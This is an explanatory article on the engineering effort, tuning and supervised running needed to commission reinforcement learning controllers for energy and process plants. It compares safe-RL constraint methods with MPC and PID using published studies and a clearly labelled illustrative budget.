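*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) measured how well an agent performs before and during training. The simulated site had wind and solar power, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and storage for heat and electricity. The agent set the equipment's output every 15 minutes. The grid could cover any electricity shortage, but the site had to produce its own heat and match the demand to within 15%.

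Two proposed methods check each action before it reaches the equipment. Both predict how much heat the action will produce and compare that amount with the demand.

- **SafeFallback** executes the action if it passes. Otherwise a simple rule chooses the action for that step: the combined heat and power unit supplies the heat if demand is within its range, and the boiler covers the rest. The agent then learns from two records. One contains the rule's action and its reward, and the other contains the agent's rejected action with the same reward minus a penalty.
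- **GiveSafe** has no fallback rule. If an action fails the check, the agent receives a penalty and chooses again, until an action passes. The equipment does nothing new in the meantime.

On a real plant, GiveSafe would also need a time limit and a default action, because the agent might not find a safe action before the next step is due.

The table compares both methods with an unconstrained agent and with OptLayer, an older safety filter. The score combines energy cost with how well heat production matches demand, and 100% is the unconstrained agent's score after training. Training lasted 15 simulated years, and the figures are averages of five runs.

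| Method | Score at start | Score at end | Heat mismatch at start | Heat mismatch at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

The unconstrained agent needed about 2 years and 5 months of simulated operation to reach SafeFallback's starting score, and 1 year and 5 months to reach GiveSafe's. Skipping that training on a real site would save a very large amount of plant time and avoid a lot of wasted or missing heat, which is the site's equivalent of off-specification product. The saving matters much less in a simulator, because a simulated year ran in 24 minutes on the team's laptop and the 2 years and 5 months took about an hour.

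SafeFallback's good start also came more from the fallback rule than from the agent. Before training, most of the agent's random actions failed the check, so the rule ran the site most of the time. The agent contributed the later rise from 94.6% to 102.9%. SafeFallback's small final lead over the unconstrained agent may have other causes, since the two used different learning settings.

Training directly on a site would still be slow. The heat mismatch took about three simulated years to settle, and Ceusters and colleagues point out that the agent would need suitable learning settings from the start. They found theirs by searching in simulation, so the safe method still required tuning runs beforehand.

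### An illustrative budget

Suppose a project takes 10 weeks of modelling, 4 weeks of tuning and 26 weeks of advisory running. The 26 weeks are based on a reported case, the six-month advisory stage at Yokkaichi. The other figures are invented. The working days below are also invented, and assume that one engineer works full-time on modelling and tuning and one day a week during the advisory stage.

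| Stage | Weeks | Engineer-days |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 10 | 50 |
| Tuning | 4 | 20 |
| Advisory running | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 40 | 96 |

Removing all the tuning would shorten the project by 4 weeks, or 10%, while halving the advisory stage would save 13 weeks, or 32.5%. An owner who wants the controller in service sooner should therefore first consider shortening the advisory stage.

The order reverses for engineers' time. Removing the tuning saves 20 days, or 21% of the total, while halving the advisory stage saves 13 days, or 14%. The table leaves out operators' time during the advisory stage, which could change the order again. Delayed savings could also change it, although the plant already gets some of the benefit whenever operators accept good advice.

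The proportions also depend on the process. If the process is too fast for an advisory stage, tuning would take 4 of the remaining 14 weeks, or 29%, not counting any extra shadow running that replaces the advisory stage.

No published case appears to show an advisory stage that ended sooner because of how the agent handled constraints. Better constraint handling could plausibly shorten supervised running, since operators might need less time to trust an agent that a fixed limit keeps away from danger. But a safety filter does not prevent strange behaviour within the limits, and the operators at Yokkaichi were nervous about unfamiliar valve movements.

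### What constraint methods add

To check the agent's actions, Ceusters and colleagues had to train models of five pieces of equipment on historical data. The boiler model's average error was 0.34% of its range, but the heat storage model's was 1.37%, because storage is harder to model. When the team substituted simpler equations, SafeFallback's initial heat mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. On the research engine at Aachen, mapping the safe limits took more running time than training the agent.

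Engineers have to test the safety filter with faulty sensors, worn equipment and disturbances near the limits, then repeat the tests when the plant changes. A penalty doesn't need these tests because nobody relies on it to stop an unsafe action.

To set a budget, someone has to express acceptable damage or discomfort as a number. This can be easier than finding a penalty weight, and a wide range of budgets gave usable results in the simulated office at Purdue. But the heat pump study shows that an unachievable budget can turn a self-adjusting multiplier into a fixed penalty.

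The engineer has to choose the multiplier's learning rate and its cap. Liebeskind and colleagues included the learning rate in their automatic search but set the cap themselves. Training with the multiplier took 8% longer for one algorithm and 24% longer for the other.

Learning from recorded data still requires choosing weights for competing objectives. *HOFLON* balances expected profit, closeness to past operation and smooth control moves. It uses one set of weights per case, without fine tuning, and lists automatic adjustment as future work.

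In the illustrative budget, suppose a safety filter cuts tuning from four weeks to one but adds three weeks of limit modelling and two of validation. The project then takes two weeks longer, unless the filter also shortens the advisory stage by two weeks, or about 8%. Even without that saving, the filter might be worth the extra time because of the trips it prevents.

### How much work MPC takes

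MPC avoids part of this cost because engineers enter the limits directly into its optimisation. However, it needs a good model, which somebody has to keep up to date. *Implementation and assessment of Advanced Reinforcement Learning methods*, Simethy's master's thesis prepared with the automation company ABB, describes frequent model updates in the process industry as slow and disruptive to production, but gives no figures for this effort.

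There are detailed figures for a house. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reports about 190 engineer-days to install, commission and maintain MPC for a heat pump. Of these, 150 went into work that a second house would not need, such as the database, the software and the connection to the thermostat. The team would have to repeat the other 40:

| Repeated work | Engineer-days |
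|---|---|
| Fitting the building and equipment models | 20 |
| Tuning the controller | 10 |
| Maintenance despite network failures | 10 |
| Installing power sensors | 0.5 |

Tuning took a quarter of the repeated work even though model predictive control handles limits directly. Comfort limits are usually soft, so an engineer still has to choose how heavily to penalize discomfort. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) describes a 60-day summer test in which the team lost seven days to controller problems, including a badly tuned discomfort penalty, and another seven to faulty Wi-Fi.

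Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, later tested an RL agent in the house used for the 190-day project. Developing the agent took about 45 student-days, but it reused infrastructure on which the MPC project had spent 150. For a new house with existing data, the researchers estimate nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. Both estimates include four days for sensors and connections, which leaves five days of control work for MPC and two for RL.

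The agent reduced heating energy by about 21% and MPC reduced it by 18%, a difference well within the uncertainty. During the RL month, the occupants reported discomfort three times. Network and measurement failures stopped the agent five times, for about a week in total, and each took half a day to two days to fix. Such failures are worse for an agent that learns in operation. If the software records a command that never reached the thermostat, the agent learns from a false result.

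These estimates cannot be scaled up directly to a chemical plant. A house needs no comparable hazard analysis or formal approval, and it has no production losses. The agent also used a physical model of the house and planned ahead much like MPC, so its six days are weak evidence for an agent that needs a detailed simulator. The study compared RL with MPC under the same hard minimum setpoint of 17 °C and did not compare ways of handling constraints.

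Much of the commissioning work has little to do with the control method. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a 2023 workshop where several field teams said practical problems took far more effort than developing and implementing their algorithms. One recurring problem was building good relationships with operators and occupants, which took time and persistence.

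### When to choose RL and when to keep MPC or PID

RL is easiest to justify where conventional automation has failed and people still make frequent adjustments by hand, as they did at Yokkaichi. It also makes sense where a company has many similar units, because they can share the one-time work. In the MPC figures for the house, the one-time work is 150 days and each house adds 40, so one house takes 190 days but ten take an average of 55 days each. Repetition would reduce the average for RL in the same way.

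A trained policy also runs much faster than MPC. In the simulated Brussels house, an RL agent took about 22 microseconds per decision and MPC took about four seconds. Both are fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes, so the difference matters only for fast processes, small control computers or models that take very long to solve.

MPC is usually the better choice where a good model already exists and limits change often. An engineer can enter a new limit and test it, whereas an RL agent may need retraining and a new round of approval tests. MPC with strict limits also did well in the heat pump study, using 8% less electricity than the PI controller and causing far less discomfort. Its advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the MPC in the study had perfect weather forecasts and more information than the agents.

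PID is worth keeping where reinforcement learning would save little money. If the 96 engineer-days in the illustrative budget cost €1,000 each, the owner spends €96,000, excluding plant time and lost production. A saving of €200,000 a year would repay this in about six months, but a saving of €20,000 a year would take almost five years, and retraining would add to the cost. The saving should be measured against a freshly tuned PID controller, since a few days of retuning may achieve much of it.

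For a plant with a working MPC, the available evidence gives no good reason to expect that switching to RL would make commissioning cheaper. Better operation or less maintenance would have to justify the switch.

### The claim of 30 trials

In an interview with Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan, Chemical Processing said the company's FKDPP algorithm builds robust models in just 30 learning trials and reduces implementation time. Gopalakrishnan said deployment takes one to two years at most, because the company has to test and validate the agent before it controls a plant.

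The two figures are compatible because the 30 trials cover only the agent's training in a simulator. The interview does not define a trial. If a trial is a training episode, the number of decisions depends on the episode's length. With a decision every 15 minutes, 30 one-day episodes contain 2,880 decisions, while 30 30-day episodes contain 86,400.

The number also leaves out most of the commissioning work, including the simulator, the choice of reward and limits, the tests and the advisory stage. It may also leave out earlier training attempts, since nobody has published how often the engineers at Yokkaichi retrained the agent before they accepted it.

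Learning in few trials is an advantage when each trial takes a lot of time or money, as it does on a plant or a very slow simulator. But if training in a fast simulator takes a week, eliminating it would shorten a one-year project by only 2%. A buyer should ask how long a trial lasts, how many full training runs the engineers did, and how many working days the project took to reach routine use.

### A log that could answer the question

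A project can record most of the missing evidence at little cost if it starts on the first day.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Working time | Hours for each person, divided among the seven cost items |
| Constraint work | Separate hours for penalty weights, budgets, multiplier settings, limit models and filter tests |
| Training runs | Every run, including abandoned ones, with its computer time and the reason for each change |
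| Plant time | Hours of trials, energy used and production lost |
| Off-specification product | Quantity and loss in value, compared with normal operation |
| Trips and near-trips | Cause, downtime and cost, and whether the agent was in control |
| Supervised running | Start and end dates, rejected advice, interventions and the reason for any extension |
| Approval | Reviewers' hours, failed tests and repeated tests |
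| Final result | Performance and violations in a test fixed before training |

*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists similar criteria for judging RL in process control, including training time, disturbance to the plant and the settings an engineer has to choose. The list also needs to include working hours and money, since a method can have few settings and still take weeks to get right.

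The log is most useful if a company commissions several similar units. The company could randomly assign penalties to some units and another constraint method to the rest, with separate teams and the same pass mark for performance and violations. Trying both methods in turn on one unit would favour the second, because work on it would reuse the simulator and lessons from the first. The comparison needs to include projects that stop early, or the method that fails most often could look the cheapest.

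A company with only one unit can still compare the tuning stage. Two engineers with similar experience can start from the same simulator and limits. One tunes penalty weights and the other uses a constraint method, and both log their hours until their policy passes the common test. Any difference in hours on a single task would mostly reflect the engineers, so they should swap methods on a second task.

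Supervised running needs exit tests that the agent can pass early. If the plan fixes the advisory stage at six months, that stage will last six months however well the agent handles its limits, and the log will show no saving.
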